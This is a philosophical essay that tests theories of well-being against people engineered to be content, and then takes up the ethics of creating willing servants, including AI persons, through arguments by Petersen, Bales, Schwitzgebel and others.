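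The planners could avoid the objection by choosing Nell's temperament but not her values. They could give her a sharp eye for colour, a dislike of surprises and a warm response to praise, then let her try carpentry, football and buttons and find out which she loves. Her values would emerge from experience, as Ruth's did. If she tried other work and came back each time, like Lena, her values would also keep responding to evidence. To exclude her, Raibley would have to say that a temperament can be a basis for a person's values only if nobody chose it.

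On Dorsey's theory, whether sorting buttons is good for Nell depends only on whether she would believe it is if her evaluative beliefs were coherent. They already are, and she believes it. His theory may even be the easiest for a planner to satisfy, since the whispers in Huxley's dormitories were designed to produce beliefs, and a planner who whispered more consistently would leave no contradictions to remove. Dorsey also holds that the value shuffleboard would have for someone after taking a pill can't be a prudential reason to take it. This restriction doesn't apply to Nell, because she never exchanged harder values for easier ones. Frugé doubts the restriction. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes gardening may decide that life would be better with a hobby and set out to love gardening, and this seems prudent.

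Basing welfare on belief also has an odd consequence for the *welfare nihilists* Kelley discusses, who believe that nothing is good or bad for anybody. On Dorsey's view, it seems, nothing could benefit or harm them, which Kelley finds implausible. The planners could exploit this by making a second town whose people could suffer but could never form the idea of something being bad for them. On this view, the planners could then treat those people however they liked without making anyone worse off.

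### Does human nature limit what people can value?

A value theorist can reply that real people aren't so malleable. In an example Raibley takes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, a woman called Lynn is horrified to discover that she is a lesbian and makes avoiding sex with women one of her firmest values. Even if she identifies with that value completely and lives up to it for decades, Raibley thinks she is faring less well than she might, because the value conflicts with feelings she can't easily change. Haybron's attorney, Claudia, has a similar problem, since she sticks with a career that keeps her anxious and short-tempered.

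Psychologists have evidence for limits of this kind. Mark Fabian combines Tiberius's theory with several psychological theories, including self-determination theory, according to which people need some control over their lives, a sense of competence and close relationships. If that is right, a government that taught ordinary people to value obedience and solitude would probably make them miserable, however sincerely they held those values. The reply therefore succeeds against most of the methods available to real governments and advertisers, who can change what people believe and admire but not their temperaments. It also succeeds against Huxley's state, as long as its citizens need *soma*.

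Nell's planners designed her temperament along with her values. Raibley says Lynn's values should give way because her feelings are the part that "cannot easily be changed", but a planner who can change both has no reason to start with the values. Raibley's condition requires only that the two match, and people designed for a match will meet it better than the rest of us, who get our values from our parents and our moods from our genes. Raibley and Tiberius have since written a joint account of well-being. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026), Raibley believes people should pick values that suit their temperament and make sense given their resources and culture. That is good advice, but Nell's planners already followed it when they chose her values.

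Giving emotions a larger role doesn't help. The Notre Dame reviewer finds Tiberius ambiguous about why emotions matter. They may matter only because people whose feelings support their values are more likely to fulfil those values. A strong-willed ascetic who overrides his feelings would then do well, and so would anyone whose planner made her strong-willed enough. Or emotional fulfilment may matter in its own right. That would explain why a depressed person who values nothing is badly off, but it would also count Nell's emotional fulfilment in her favour.

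Raibley makes a related reply about a willing addict who lives in a concrete bunker with feeding tubes and a device that stimulates her brain, and who values only the feeling it gives her. He suspects that her life couldn't continue as described. With no changing surroundings and nobody to respond to her, she might lose the ability to think about who she is or wants to be, and so lose her values. This is quite plausible for a human being. But the planners can give Nell neighbours and new consignments of buttons. And if they could design a mind that kept this ability in a bunker, Raibley would need another reason to deny that its owner was flourishing.

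### Does fulfilment require exercising one's capacities?

Another reply is that a flourishing life must exercise a person's abilities. Raibley says that welfare requires "functioning impressively over time as an agent". This includes deliberating, setting ends and carrying out complicated plans, which sorting buttons hardly requires.

How far this counts against Nell depends on what her functioning has to be good enough for. If it only has to be good enough to realise her own values, she does better than Ruth, whose success depends on clients, budgets and planning committees. If she must function impressively by some independent standard, she falls short, but then her life goes worse for lack of something she doesn't value and wouldn't miss. Raibley already accepts a result like this for anorexia. He says a woman whose illness has ruined her health has a subpar life even if she sincerely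 approves of it. But he can point to other things she values, such as her friendships or career, which the illness puts at risk. Nell has no frustrated ambition that a more demanding life would help her achieve.

The planners could also make the work harder. Suppose the town's buttons come from thousands of workshops over three centuries, and Nell has to work out where and when each was made from its thread marks, dyes and wear. She would need patience, a good memory and skill in argument, because the neighbours would dispute her conclusions on Saturdays. Many people who felt sorry for the original Nell would feel less sorry for this one, who resembles an archaeologist or a keen stamp collector. So the demand that people exercise their capacities does some good, because planners would have to create richer lives to meet it. But the new work also gives Nell knowledge of the past, and people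 may be responding to that. To test this, we could suppose that the planners invented the workshops and designed the thread marks as a puzzle, and that Nell knows this and enjoys the work just as much. Anyone whose pity returns was probably responding to the knowledge, and none of the three theories gives knowledge any weight unless the person who has it values it.

Raibley could insist on a fixed standard by appealing to human nature. He describes flourishing as "the optimal functioning of the human action-guiding system" over a normal human lifespan. For ordinary people, this is a reasonable guide to how much planning and activity a good life should contain. But suppose the planners create people who live for thirty years, can't think more than a week ahead, and fulfil all their values within those limits. By the human standard they fare badly. But we don't think a healthy dog fares badly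 because it dies at fourteen and makes no plans, so the human standard can't apply to every creature. If each creature is instead judged by the standard of its own kind, then whoever designs a new kind also sets the standard by which its members flourish.

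## Do hybrid and objective-list theories avoid the problem, and at what cost?

Value theorists take the standard for Nell's life from Nell herself or from others of her kind, which is why her planners could set it. Objective-list theorists take the standard from neither. If knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, breeding people who don't mind ignorance can't make it harmless.

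Theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. Badhwar quotes Derek Parfit's, which includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. She also quotes Richard Arneson's, which includes pleasure, especially in what is excellent, deep friendships, interesting work and significant achievement in art or science.

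### Scoring a worker who loves her job

Suppose a list has five goods, and we score Mab, who loves pressing lids onto jars, and Ruth, the ambitious architect, from 0 to 10 on each.

| Good | Mab | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 4 |
| Friendship | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 7 |
| Achievement | 1 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 19 | 32 |

Mab delights in her work and is fond of her coworkers, but she knows little beyond the factory, achieves nothing difficult, and does a job the hatchery chose for her. She scored 50 to Ruth's 16 on the desire theory, but on this list she scores 19 to Ruth's 32.

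That result assumes that the five goods matter equally. If a unit of pleasure counts for a little over three times as much as a unit of any other good, Mab is ahead again. The result also depends on which goods are on the list, since the two women tie at 17 if knowledge and autonomy are left out.

Pleasure may have no upper limit, either. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, notes that on a simple list, sufficiently intense mindless pleasures could make up for the absence of everything else. For Mab, the pleasure score would have to exceed 23. He also considers a *balancing* list, on which a good matters more, relative to the others, the less of it a person has had. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of the scores, which raises the threshold for Mab's pleasure to about 51. But Hurka grants that an immense amount of pleasure could still outweigh the lack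 of other goods.

A theorist could leave pleasure off the list, as Parfit's example does, but then Ruth would be no worse off if she no longer enjoyed anything. Capping the contribution of pleasure is more plausible, but the theorist would then need a reason, independent of the desired ranking, for setting the cap low enough to keep Mab's well-being below Ruth's.

Even so, an objective list makes the planners' task much harder. On the desire theory, they can give people whichever wants are easiest to satisfy. Pleasure is still easy to supply on an objective list, but to raise the other scores the planners have to provide real friends, true beliefs and difficult work.

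### Enjoying what is good

Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have seen half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Knowledge that gives no pleasure would then be worth little, and so would pleasure in most other things. Hurka calls a hybrid theory *radical* if neither part has any value without the other, and *moderate* if each part has some value alone and extra value when they are combined. Susan Wolf's account of a meaningful life, in which "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", is moderate.

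Shelly Kagan's version identifies well-being with enjoying objective goods. As Hurka explains it, the goods do nothing for a person's well-being unless the person enjoys them, and enjoying anything else does at most a little. The person must also enjoy the good itself, and the good must cause the enjoyment. Someone who reads poetry while enjoying a bar of chocolate has an objective good and a pleasure, but does not enjoy the poetry. So the planners couldn't make Mab much better off by playing physics lectures over the factory loudspeakers while she delighted in her lids. She would have to enjoy the physics, and the physics, not a pill, would have to cause her enjoyment.

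Kagan would therefore count Mab's affection for her workmates in full and her delight in lids for little or nothing. He also distinguishes how well off a person is from how good their life is, and allows that knowledge alone can improve a life. The lectures might then improve Mab's life without making her better off.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a related requirement, the *endorsement constraint*, which holds that nothing makes people's lives better unless they endorse it. He used it to argue that forcing people into lives that are supposedly better than the ones they believe in is self-defeating. On his view, the state can't improve Mab's life by making her attend evening classes she thinks are worthless. But her endorsement doesn't make her present life good, because Dworkin thinks people can be wrong about how to live.

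The planners could get around the constraint by making Mab endorse the classes. Dworkin would not count an endorsement produced by hypnosis or brainwashing. Christopher Wolfe (1994), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, calls Dworkin's limits on later endorsement arbitrary, and notes that many people's convictions are unreflective and that the law inevitably helps to shape them. Such limits could also exclude too much, because if manufactured endorsement never counts, neither does Mab's endorsement of her friendships, and the constraint implies that her friends do her no good.

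### When liking something makes it good

Radical hybrids give too little value to harmless enthusiasms. Suppose two otherwise similar women press lids all day, one with delight and the other with neither pleasure nor pain. On Parfit's compromise, the delight does the first woman little or no good, which is hard to believe. Hybrid theorists can avoid this result by adopting a view of the kind Woodard (2019) describes in *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, on which each component amplifies the value of the other without being necessary for it. The first woman would then benefit from her delight in the lids, and would benefit more if she took equal delight in something worthwhile.

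Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, discuss John Rawls's grass counter alongside friendship. They argue that some goods get their value partly from objective features and partly from *warrantless* attitudes, which nothing about their object calls for. In their larger theory, which they call a robust hybrid, attitudes affect well-being in two ways. An attitude can respond to something good, as when someone loves a friend who deserves it. It can also make an indifferent thing good for a person. If you much prefer the taste of one whisky to another, drinking the one you prefer is better for you, even though neither taste deserves to be preferred.

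Kagan's theory gives attitudes the first role but hardly any of the second, so Wall and Sobel classify it as objective. Hurka reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it means for a pleasure to fit its object. A pleasure in poetry is fitting whether or not the reader has any attitude towards that pleasure. Painful attitudes, such as distress at someone else's pain, can be fitting too. He concludes that most of these theories combine two objective elements rather than a subjective one and an objective one.

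Wall and Sobel argue that if we accept the whisky case, we should also accept similar cases that don't involve sensations. Parfit accepted that liking a sensation for no reason can matter but denied this of desires for anything else, a restriction Wall and Sobel find unmotivated. They say an adviser who cared about the grass counter would want him to like counting grass if he was going to do it anyway. They hold that warrantless attitudes can benefit a person, at least when the person has an accurate idea of the object and the attitude doesn't conflict with objective values.

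Mab meets both conditions. She knows exactly what pressing lids is like, and there is nothing bad about it. So on this theory, her delight benefits her.

But Wall and Sobel also hold that a life is good for a person only if it is acceptable from both an objective and a subjective point of view. A life of agony isn't good even if it includes great knowledge, and neither is a pointless life, however satisfying. Ivo, who wants only to keep his pegs upright, would not have a good life even though he would benefit every day from tending them.

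The verdict on Mab is less clear because she has friends. Wall and Sobel don't say how much objective value a good life needs, and they admit the idea of a good life is somewhat vague. They also assume there are objective goods, so they give a committed subjectivist no reason to think anything is wrong with Ivo's life.

### Giving more weight to fitting desires

Forrester keeps the desire theorist's sum of satisfied desires but weights each desire by how fitting it is. *The Desire Machine* defends this by comparing desire with other attitudes. Fear is fitting when its object could harm you, admiration when its object is admirable, and belief when it is true. These attitudes represent their objects in a certain way and can be mistaken. Forrester thinks desires represent their objects as good, and that it would be surprising if desires alone had no standard of correctness.

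A subjectivist can reply that wanting may be more like thirst than like fear or belief, which can be mistaken. Nobody is mistaken in preferring one whisky to another. A preference for lids over novels is harder to classify, because it could be a matter of taste or a failure to see what novels have to offer.

If we give each desire a weight between 0 and 1, Mab's score falls below 50, but it may not fall below Ruth's 16. Suppose all of Ruth's desires have a weight of 1, as do the three of Mab's ten desires that concern her friends, which give Mab 15 points. For Ruth to score higher, Mab's other seven desires would need a weight below about 0.03. Forrester doesn't claim that unfitting desires count for nothing, so the theory could easily rank Mab above Ruth, and Ruth would still be suffering for the four desires she can't satisfy.

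Forrester concedes that this is no longer pure subjectivism, because whether something is worth wanting doesn't depend on what the person actually wants. He calls it only a partial departure, though, because what is fitting can vary between individuals. It is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. A planner could take advantage of this, because the planner chose Mab's nature, and perhaps that nature makes it fitting for her to want lids. To avoid this, Forrester would have to say that some things are worth wanting for anyone who can appreciate them, and that Mab can appreciate more than lids.

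### The price of objective goods

The usual complaint about objective lists is that they alienate people from their own good. Kagan worries that an objective-list theorist would have to say that someone who had all the right goods, but cared for none of them and was utterly miserable, was extremely well off. Joint-necessity hybrids avoid this problem by also requiring that the person enjoy or desire the goods.

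Alwood argues that every theory allows some alienation. He describes John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. If the desire theory is true, John benefits whenever he gets an ordinary thing he wants, though he sincerely denies it. This shows that people can fail to recognise their own good, but it doesn't make Henry's unwanted knowledge of insects look any more valuable, because John at least wanted what he got.

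Wall and Sobel raise a further problem for hybrid theories. Suppose Mab learns geometry and mildly enjoys it, but likes lids much more. A hybrid theorist who takes objective value seriously will want to say that geometry may still be better for her, but Mab would find that claim alienating too. If hybrid theorists can accept that what people value less is sometimes better for them, Wall and Sobel see no reason to deny that what people don't value at all can be good for them. A child whose parents make her learn the violin may benefit from developing her talent, even if she never comes to like it. But Wall and Sobel think friendship is good only for people who enjoy their friends' company.

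Joint-necessity hybrids have their own problem, the *missing desires objection*. David Brink argues against ideal-desire theories that a simple, one-dimensional life is very bad for anyone with normal capacities, even if that person would want it after ideal deliberation. Lauinger considers the same objection to hybrids in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. On his own hybrid theory, knowledge is part of people's welfare only if they desire it. Mab doesn't desire it, so on this theory her ignorance is no loss to her.

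Lauinger replies that almost everybody has these desires. If a man takes the subway to see beautiful paintings and a plane to see beautiful mountains, the best explanation is that he has a stable, largely unconscious desire for beauty. A recluse may want friends but fear getting hurt. Lauinger thinks the desire for friendship really is absent in some severely autistic people who show no interest in it. In such rare cases, he argues, the capacity is absent too, and people can't benefit from goods they can't engage in.

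This reply doesn't help with Mab, who could learn about the world but has no wish to. Lauinger would set her aside, because he considers only cases that we have good evidence could occur in our world or one much like it. But this restriction also protects subjectivists. If critics can't appeal to Mab or Ivo, they have to go back to real slaves and exhausted labourers, whose suffering subjective theories already count. Lauinger's appeal to capacity also has the unfortunate implication that the hatchery, by stunting the brain of Joss, the lift operator, ensured that his lack of knowledge was no loss to him.

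Critics also call objective theories elitist. Badhwar thinks this charge is fair only against theorists who make a high degree of intellectual or cultural achievement essential to well-being. She adds that some people find it harder than others to be happy, yet nobody takes this as a reason to leave happiness out of a theory of well-being. She also distinguishes judging that a life is going badly from telling the person so, which would normally be presumptuous. Her theory also doesn't support forcing Mab to study, because she thinks worthwhile things become part of people's well-being only if they enjoy or value them.

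Objective lists also look arbitrary. Parfit's includes being a good parent and Arneson's doesn't, and a theorist who just lists goods hasn't explained why pressing lids isn't one. Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that every existing theory of what is good for people leaves out something that intuitively belongs, sometimes can't plausibly explain what makes a thing good for someone, or both.

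Objectivists can point out that subjectivists must also explain why getting what you want should be good for you when all you want is upright pegs. But subjectivists can at least answer that the pegs matter to Ivo. Objectivists can easily say what is admirable about understanding geometry, but have more trouble saying why understanding it would be good for Mab, who doesn't care about it.

### People engineered to love good things

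Suppose a more ambitious hatchery designs Pia to love mathematics, care deeply about her friends and enjoy hard work. She spends six years on a conjecture and tries two approaches that fail before she proves it. She nurses a colleague through a long illness. She knows the hatchery gave her these passions, and she is glad to have them.

On the five-item list, Pia might score 8 for pleasure and 9 each for friendship, knowledge and achievement. A theorist who thinks her origin deprives her of autonomy could give her 1 for it, and her total would still be 36, against Ruth's 32. If autonomy just means thinking for herself, she might score 9 for it and reach 44. She also does well on the other theories in this section.

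| Theory | Mab's delight in lids | Knowledge Mab doesn't want | Pia's love of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list including pleasure | Good for her, as pleasure | Would be good for her | Good for her as pleasure, knowledge and achievement |
| Enjoying or wanting what is good | Little or no good | Would do her little or no good | Good for her |
| Robust hybrid | Good for her, but can't make a life good by itself | Could be good for her | Good for her |
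| Satisfied desires weighted by fit | Some good, perhaps very little | Would do her no good | Good for her, at a high weight |

Planners made both women, so if Pia has an excellent life and Mab has a poor one, being designed can't explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the planners gave them different things to love. Pia looks less strange if Lauinger is right that desires for friendship, accomplishment and beauty are built into almost everyone, possibly by evolution. She would then differ from the rest of us mainly in how strong her desires are and how she got them.

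Others blame the way people acquire their preferences. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy if injustice helped to shape them, and that this affects the person's well-being. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that a subjectivist can also object when the process overrides what someone already cares about, but neither Mab nor Pia had earlier attachments. If an unjust state bred both women because it needed jars and theorems, Enoch's argument might lower our estimate of both lives, but it wouldn't explain why Pia's still seems so much better.

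Pia's designers cannot guarantee her every good on the list. If they secretly ensured that she would prove her conjecture, the proof would be less of an achievement. If they made her adore one particular colleague whatever he was like, many people would doubt that this was friendship. To give her these goods, they have to leave her free to fail and to choose her friends, so she may end up as disappointed as Ruth.

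### Can a subjectivist agree that the fault lies in what people want?

A desire theorist can't say that wanting lids makes Mab worse off than Pia. If each has ten desires of intensity 5 and satisfies them all, each scores 50. Mab also won't tire of lids sooner than Pia tires of mathematics, because Mab's designers have made sure she never gets bored. The desire theorist can repeat Heathwood's reply that we are rating Pia higher for achievement, not for welfare. Or we may be projecting our own tastes, like someone who pities a man who enjoys the piped music at the dentist's.

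Joseph Raz describes desires that depend on their object being worthwhile, and these might help. Jane goes to art school because she believes it is worthwhile, and she would not want to go if it were worthless. If it is worthless, in an important sense she isn't getting what she wants. A desire theorist can accept this without holding that worthwhile things are good for people regardless of what they want, because the condition is part of Jane's own desire. If Mab wants to press lids only if the work is worthwhile, she may be doing less well than she thinks.

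The planners can easily leave that condition out. Wall and Sobel think people can pursue a goal without believing it objectively worthwhile, and Mab's delight could be unconditional, like a taste for whisky. Pia is more likely to have conditional desires, since she loves mathematics partly because she thinks it is worth doing. If she is wrong, perhaps because nothing is objectively worthwhile, her desires go unsatisfied while all of Mab's are satisfied. On this version of the desire theory, Mab then has the better life.

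## Is anyone harmed or wronged when contented people are created to order?

Even if Mab has an excellent life, the people who designed her may have acted wrongly. When we blame someone for how they treated another person, we can usually say what that person lost. Someone who hypnotised Ruth out of her love of architecture would deprive her of her life's work. But Ivo lost nothing when the planner created him to love pegs, because he didn't exist before then. He is glad to be alive, and if the planner had been more scrupulous, he would never have existed.

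### The non-identity problem

The *non-identity problem* is the difficulty of saying whom a choice harms when the people it affects would not otherwise have existed. *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka, 1982) traces this problem to the precariousness of existence. If your parents had conceived even a moment later, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg, and the child would have been someone else.

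The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out Derek Parfit's main example, in which a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But conserving the resources would have changed whom people met and when they had children, so the people who live in the bad times would never have existed. David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* describes such people walking to work, reading by candlelight, and having to admit that we couldn't have saved any resources for them. If their lives are still worth living, our wastefulness isn't worse for any of them. Yet nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong, which casts doubt on the natural idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

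Kavka's own example is closer to the hatchery. A couple who don't otherwise plan to have children conceive a child solely to sell it into slavery. Suppose the child's life is hard but, on balance, worth living. The couple seem to have no victim, because either a life can't be compared with never existing, in which case they haven't made the child worse off, or it can, and a life worth living is no worse than never existing and may be better. Kavka still thinks they act wrongly, and it is hard to disagree.

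Ivo's case is even harder for a critic. We have to stipulate that the slave's life is worth living, which many people will doubt, but Ivo has no pain, fear or frustration to weigh against his enjoyment. Even an antifrustrationist, who thinks people are no better off with a satisfied desire than without the desire, can't say that creating Ivo was bad for him.

Not every planner can use this defence. Joss, the lift operator, and perhaps Mab began as embryos that could have developed normally, so we can compare their lives with the ones they missed. Ivo had no such alternative, because his planner chose his whole character at the outset, and choosing a very different one would presumably have made someone else.

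### Changing a person and making one

Philosophers have argued most about designing people in connection with AI. Suppose that AI systems came to have *moral status*, meaning that they mattered morally for their own sake. Their designers could make them want to serve us and enjoy it. Stephen Petersen (not the Petersen who criticised Sumner) defends doing this in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He grants that it would be wrong to change the desires of an existing person, human or robot, into servile ones that the person would have refused. But he thinks it is different to create someone who has servile desires from the start.

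Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, explains the difference by comparing two professors who each want a gifted student to carry on their work. One gives her slanted career advice, which she trusts completely. The other slips a mind-control pill into her water, with the same result. Chomanski thinks the pill is worse because it overrides abilities and values that the student developed independently of the professor. He would still think it worse than the slanted advice if it secretly improved her reasoning. But nobody can override the values of a being that has none yet, so he denies that programming a servile AI is like giving someone the pill.

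Chomanski finds a closer match in a first-year student who has no idea what career she wants. Her professor patiently gives her a love of argument and a tolerance for turgid prose, then steers her towards graduate school. Chomanski still thinks this is wrong, though less so. One might object that the student at least acquires her values slowly, while a programmer installs them at once. He replies that we could speed up the process a little at a time, and that no small increase in speed would matter morally. But a slow process gives the student chances to notice what is happening and object. Each increase in speed removes some of those chances, so many small increases can add up to a change that matters morally.

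In practice, changing someone may also be hard to distinguish from making someone. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) points out that designers who use machine learning may alter desires a system already has, which could amount to brainwashing. If a system becomes someone before its training ends, its designers can't claim to have made it from scratch.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

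Petersen asks us to imagine robots as intelligent as people that find clean laundry intensely rewarding. He thinks loving clean laundry is no more arbitrary than our taste for tea. Retrievers love fetching partly because people bred them to, and nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick. Petersen doesn't think throwing the stick would become wrong if breeders made the dog far cleverer without changing its love of fetching. He also denies that the laundry robots would be slaves, because slaves have to work against their will.

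One objection is that the same reasoning would allow us to breed happy human servants like Huxley's Deltas. Petersen also feels that this would be wrong but argues that it is surprisingly hard to say why. An Aristotelian can say that humans flourish in a particular way and that breeding Deltas engineers them away from it, but robots have no natural way of flourishing apart from the one their designers give them. A Kantian, who thinks we must respect people's ability to set their own ends, faces a dilemma. If the creature that loves laundry has this ability, we respect it by letting the creature pursue a harmless end. If the creature lacks this ability, we can't wrong it any more than we can wrong a washing machine.

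The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it concerns how we treat the creature once it exists. Letting the robot do laundry may be respectful, but the Kantian can still object that somebody gave it a love of laundry for their own convenience. Bales separates these questions and criticizes only the creation of the servants.

Petersen thinks our unease really comes from John Stuart Mill's idea that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. We feel that the designers have replaced a Socrates with a fool. Petersen agrees that turning a potential Socrates into a fool would wrong him. But someone who builds a laundry robot from scratch replaces nobody and only adds a contented creature to the world. Dolphins can't do philosophy either, and we don't think each new dolphin makes the world slightly worse.

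Petersen also thinks that people who make such robots take on duties to them. If someone invented disposable clothes, it would be wrong simply to leave the robots with nothing to wash. If a robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it to keep washing would be slavery. So a planner who made Ivo and then took away his pegs would wrong him, whatever we think of the decision to make him.

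### The people who could have existed instead

The dolphin example is a good answer to the claim that it is wrong to create a life that falls short of the best human lives. It doesn't settle whether a hatchery acts wrongly in making Mab when it could just as easily have made Pia, the mathematician. Many philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by denying that a wrong needs a victim. On this *impersonal* approach, we compare the people who would exist under each choice, whoever they are, and the community should conserve its resources because its descendants would then live better. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, defends a Wide Dual Principle, which takes account of both the total benefits and how well each person fares. Under this principle, a choice can be wrong even when it is worse for nobody.

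The impersonal approach works well for the community because its later members clearly have worse lives. For the hatchery, the answer depends on how the lives rank, which is in dispute. On the five-item list, Pia scores at least 36 and Mab 19, so the hatchery should have made Pia. On the desire theory, both score 50, so it makes no difference which of them the hatchery makes. If the choice is between Odo, who scores 50, and Ruth, who scores 16, the desire theory implies that making Ruth would be worse. So a desire theorist who takes the impersonal approach may have to recommend manufactured contentment, not merely allow it.

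Petersen draws a different awkward conclusion. If it is wrong to put a fool in the place of a Socrates, then it also seems wrong not to radically enhance children's minds once we can. He thinks this conclusion is neither obviously right nor obviously wrong.

A planner can also avoid the comparison by choosing only between creating Ivo and creating nobody. We would then have to decide whether adding one contented person makes the world better, and a critic who thinks Ivo's life is good for him will find it hard to say that it makes the world worse.

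### Wronging people without making them worse off

Bales looks for a wrong that doesn't depend on how good the servants' lives are. He imagines AI servants that are roughly as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They were created wanting only to serve. Bales argues that an act can wrong someone without making anyone worse off. For example, a husband might change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. She may be no worse off, but he wrongs her by making a choice that was hers to make.

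The example shows that a wrong needn't leave anyone worse off. It doesn't show that someone can wrong servants by creating them, because the husband overrides a choice his wife has already made, whereas the servants have made none. Bales therefore needs to explain how designers can violate autonomy without overriding a choice.

He finds one in the servants' desires, which he calls derivative. They want to vacuum because someone else wants a clean room, and to cook because someone else wants to eat. He compares them with the philosopher Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Even she has some wishes of her own, unlike the servants. Bales thinks people who live like this fail to respect themselves, and that designers who make all of someone's desires serve their own wishes fail to respect that person.

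This is a good objection to making servants, but it doesn't apply to everyone planners engineer to be content. Ivo's desires aren't derivative, since he wants his pegs upright for their own sake and nobody else cares about them. Mab may love pressing lids without caring who wants the jars.

Bales also objects to the servants' origin. He holds that if people have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests, their autonomy suffers, whatever the desires are. This objection would apply to a state that designed Mab because it needed jars sealed, but not to the kind couple who designed an identical Mab because they thought she would be happy. Bales even suspects that designers can preserve a person's autonomy if they choose her goals for the sake of her flourishing and leave her plenty of freedom in how to pursue it.

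On a stricter view, which Bales takes from Alfred Mele, creators compel people if they implant desires that those people can't in practice get rid of. Ivo's love of pegs would probably fail this test, and Pia's love of mathematics might too. We all have a few such desires, perhaps including those for food and warmth, but Bales says that they are only part of a rich mental life and that most of our other desires can change. The test therefore counts most heavily against designing someone with a single overwhelming passion. The planner could largely meet it by giving Ivo more interests and making them easier to give up.

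To explain why creating the servants could be impermissible, Bales uses an account by the philosopher Doran Smolkin. It holds, roughly, that someone wrongs you by bringing you into existence if your life will lack some of the central goods that people need in order to flourish. If autonomy is one of those goods, the account explains why Kavka's couple wrong the child they mean to sell. But the wrong then depends on what the servant's life lacks. Bales calls autonomy "a central good of a life well lived", and a subjectivist will deny that it is good for someone who has no interest in it, so his explanation still rests partly on a disputed claim about the servants' well-being.

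### Happy servants and self-respect

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, focuses more on what the servants are like than on how they came to be. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She wants nothing more than to help the girl who owns her, and at the end of the book she looks back on her service with satisfaction from a junkyard. Schwitzgebel grants that her life seems worthwhile and that the world seems richer for containing her, but he calls her creation an atrocity because she matters as much as the girl does and her makers left her unable to see it.

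He argues that self-respect is valuable in itself. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to recognise the worth of other people, and it would be strange if the only exception were oneself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then noticed that you were one of them, you wouldn't conclude that you alone deserved no respect. He also asks us to imagine changing a servile being just enough that it recognises its own worth. He thinks this change would make the world better, but admits that the argument won't persuade readers who don't share his reaction.

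Self-respect is compatible with modest work. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a sixty-year-old man who has cleaned a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He would leave if the job became bad enough. Schwitzgebel would be happy for a robot to choose such a life, preferably after a long period exploring its values. He contrasts this with AI systems that always put human interests first. A soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but dying to save the child's hand would be a mistake. An AI system that was completely safe for us would have to sacrifice itself as readily for the hand as for the child.

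Planners could satisfy Schwitzgebel and still manufacture contentment. They could make Mab more like Cam by giving her a sense of her own worth, a tendency to get angry when the foreman bullies her, and a habit of wondering whether to do something else. If her temperament still always brought her back to the jars, it isn't clear what he could object to. He says it shouldn't be certain in advance that people will accept the values they grew up with. But the planners could leave some uncertainty and still expect nearly everyone they made to be happy sealing jars.

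Schwitzgebel also argues that Klara's makers could have acted wrongly even if she would rather exist than not. Suppose two parents have a child, planning to give it a happy life and then kill it painlessly at nine so that they can spend their money on other things. The child might well prefer nine happy years to none, but the parents clearly act wrongly. In Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, people similarly raise children in order to kill them later for their organs.

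These examples show that creating someone with a life worth living doesn't excuse whatever the creators do next. But in each, the creators later do something terrible to a person who already exists and would be better off if they didn't. The parents could let the child live, just as Kavka's couple could refuse to hand over theirs. Klara's makers and Ivo's planner, by contrast, don't have to do anything more to Klara or Ivo. So the examples support a duty to treat created people well more clearly than a duty not to create contented ones.

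Robert Long, who studies the welfare of AI systems, is less troubled by willing servants. He thinks creating them is probably acceptable, though it needs serious scrutiny. Critics often complain that the servants don't choose their desires, but human beings don't choose theirs either. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours doubted that designers could ever match an AI system's wishes perfectly to its work, Long stressed that he wasn't predicting they would. Designers might produce servants who seem willing but want other things too, as Huxley's castes apparently do when they reach for *soma*. Subjectivists can easily explain why that would be bad for the servants.

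### Blaming the designer

Some responses to the non-identity problem find the wrong in the agent's motives or character. Chomanski argued in earlier work that people who design servants show the vice of manipulativeness, even if the servants are autonomous and everyone benefits. This view explains why we may think worse of the state that needed jars than of the couple who wanted Mab to be happy, although both Mabs live the same life. But it gives us no grounds for criticizing the couple unless any attempt to design someone's character counts as manipulative.

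Pruss (2026), in *We should not make human-like AI*, does object to the couple's way of making people, at least where the person is an AI. He argues that we make artefacts to serve our purposes, and that to make a person for a purpose of ours is to treat that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the person to live freely. He adds that nobody has a right to control someone by designing their basic aims in life.

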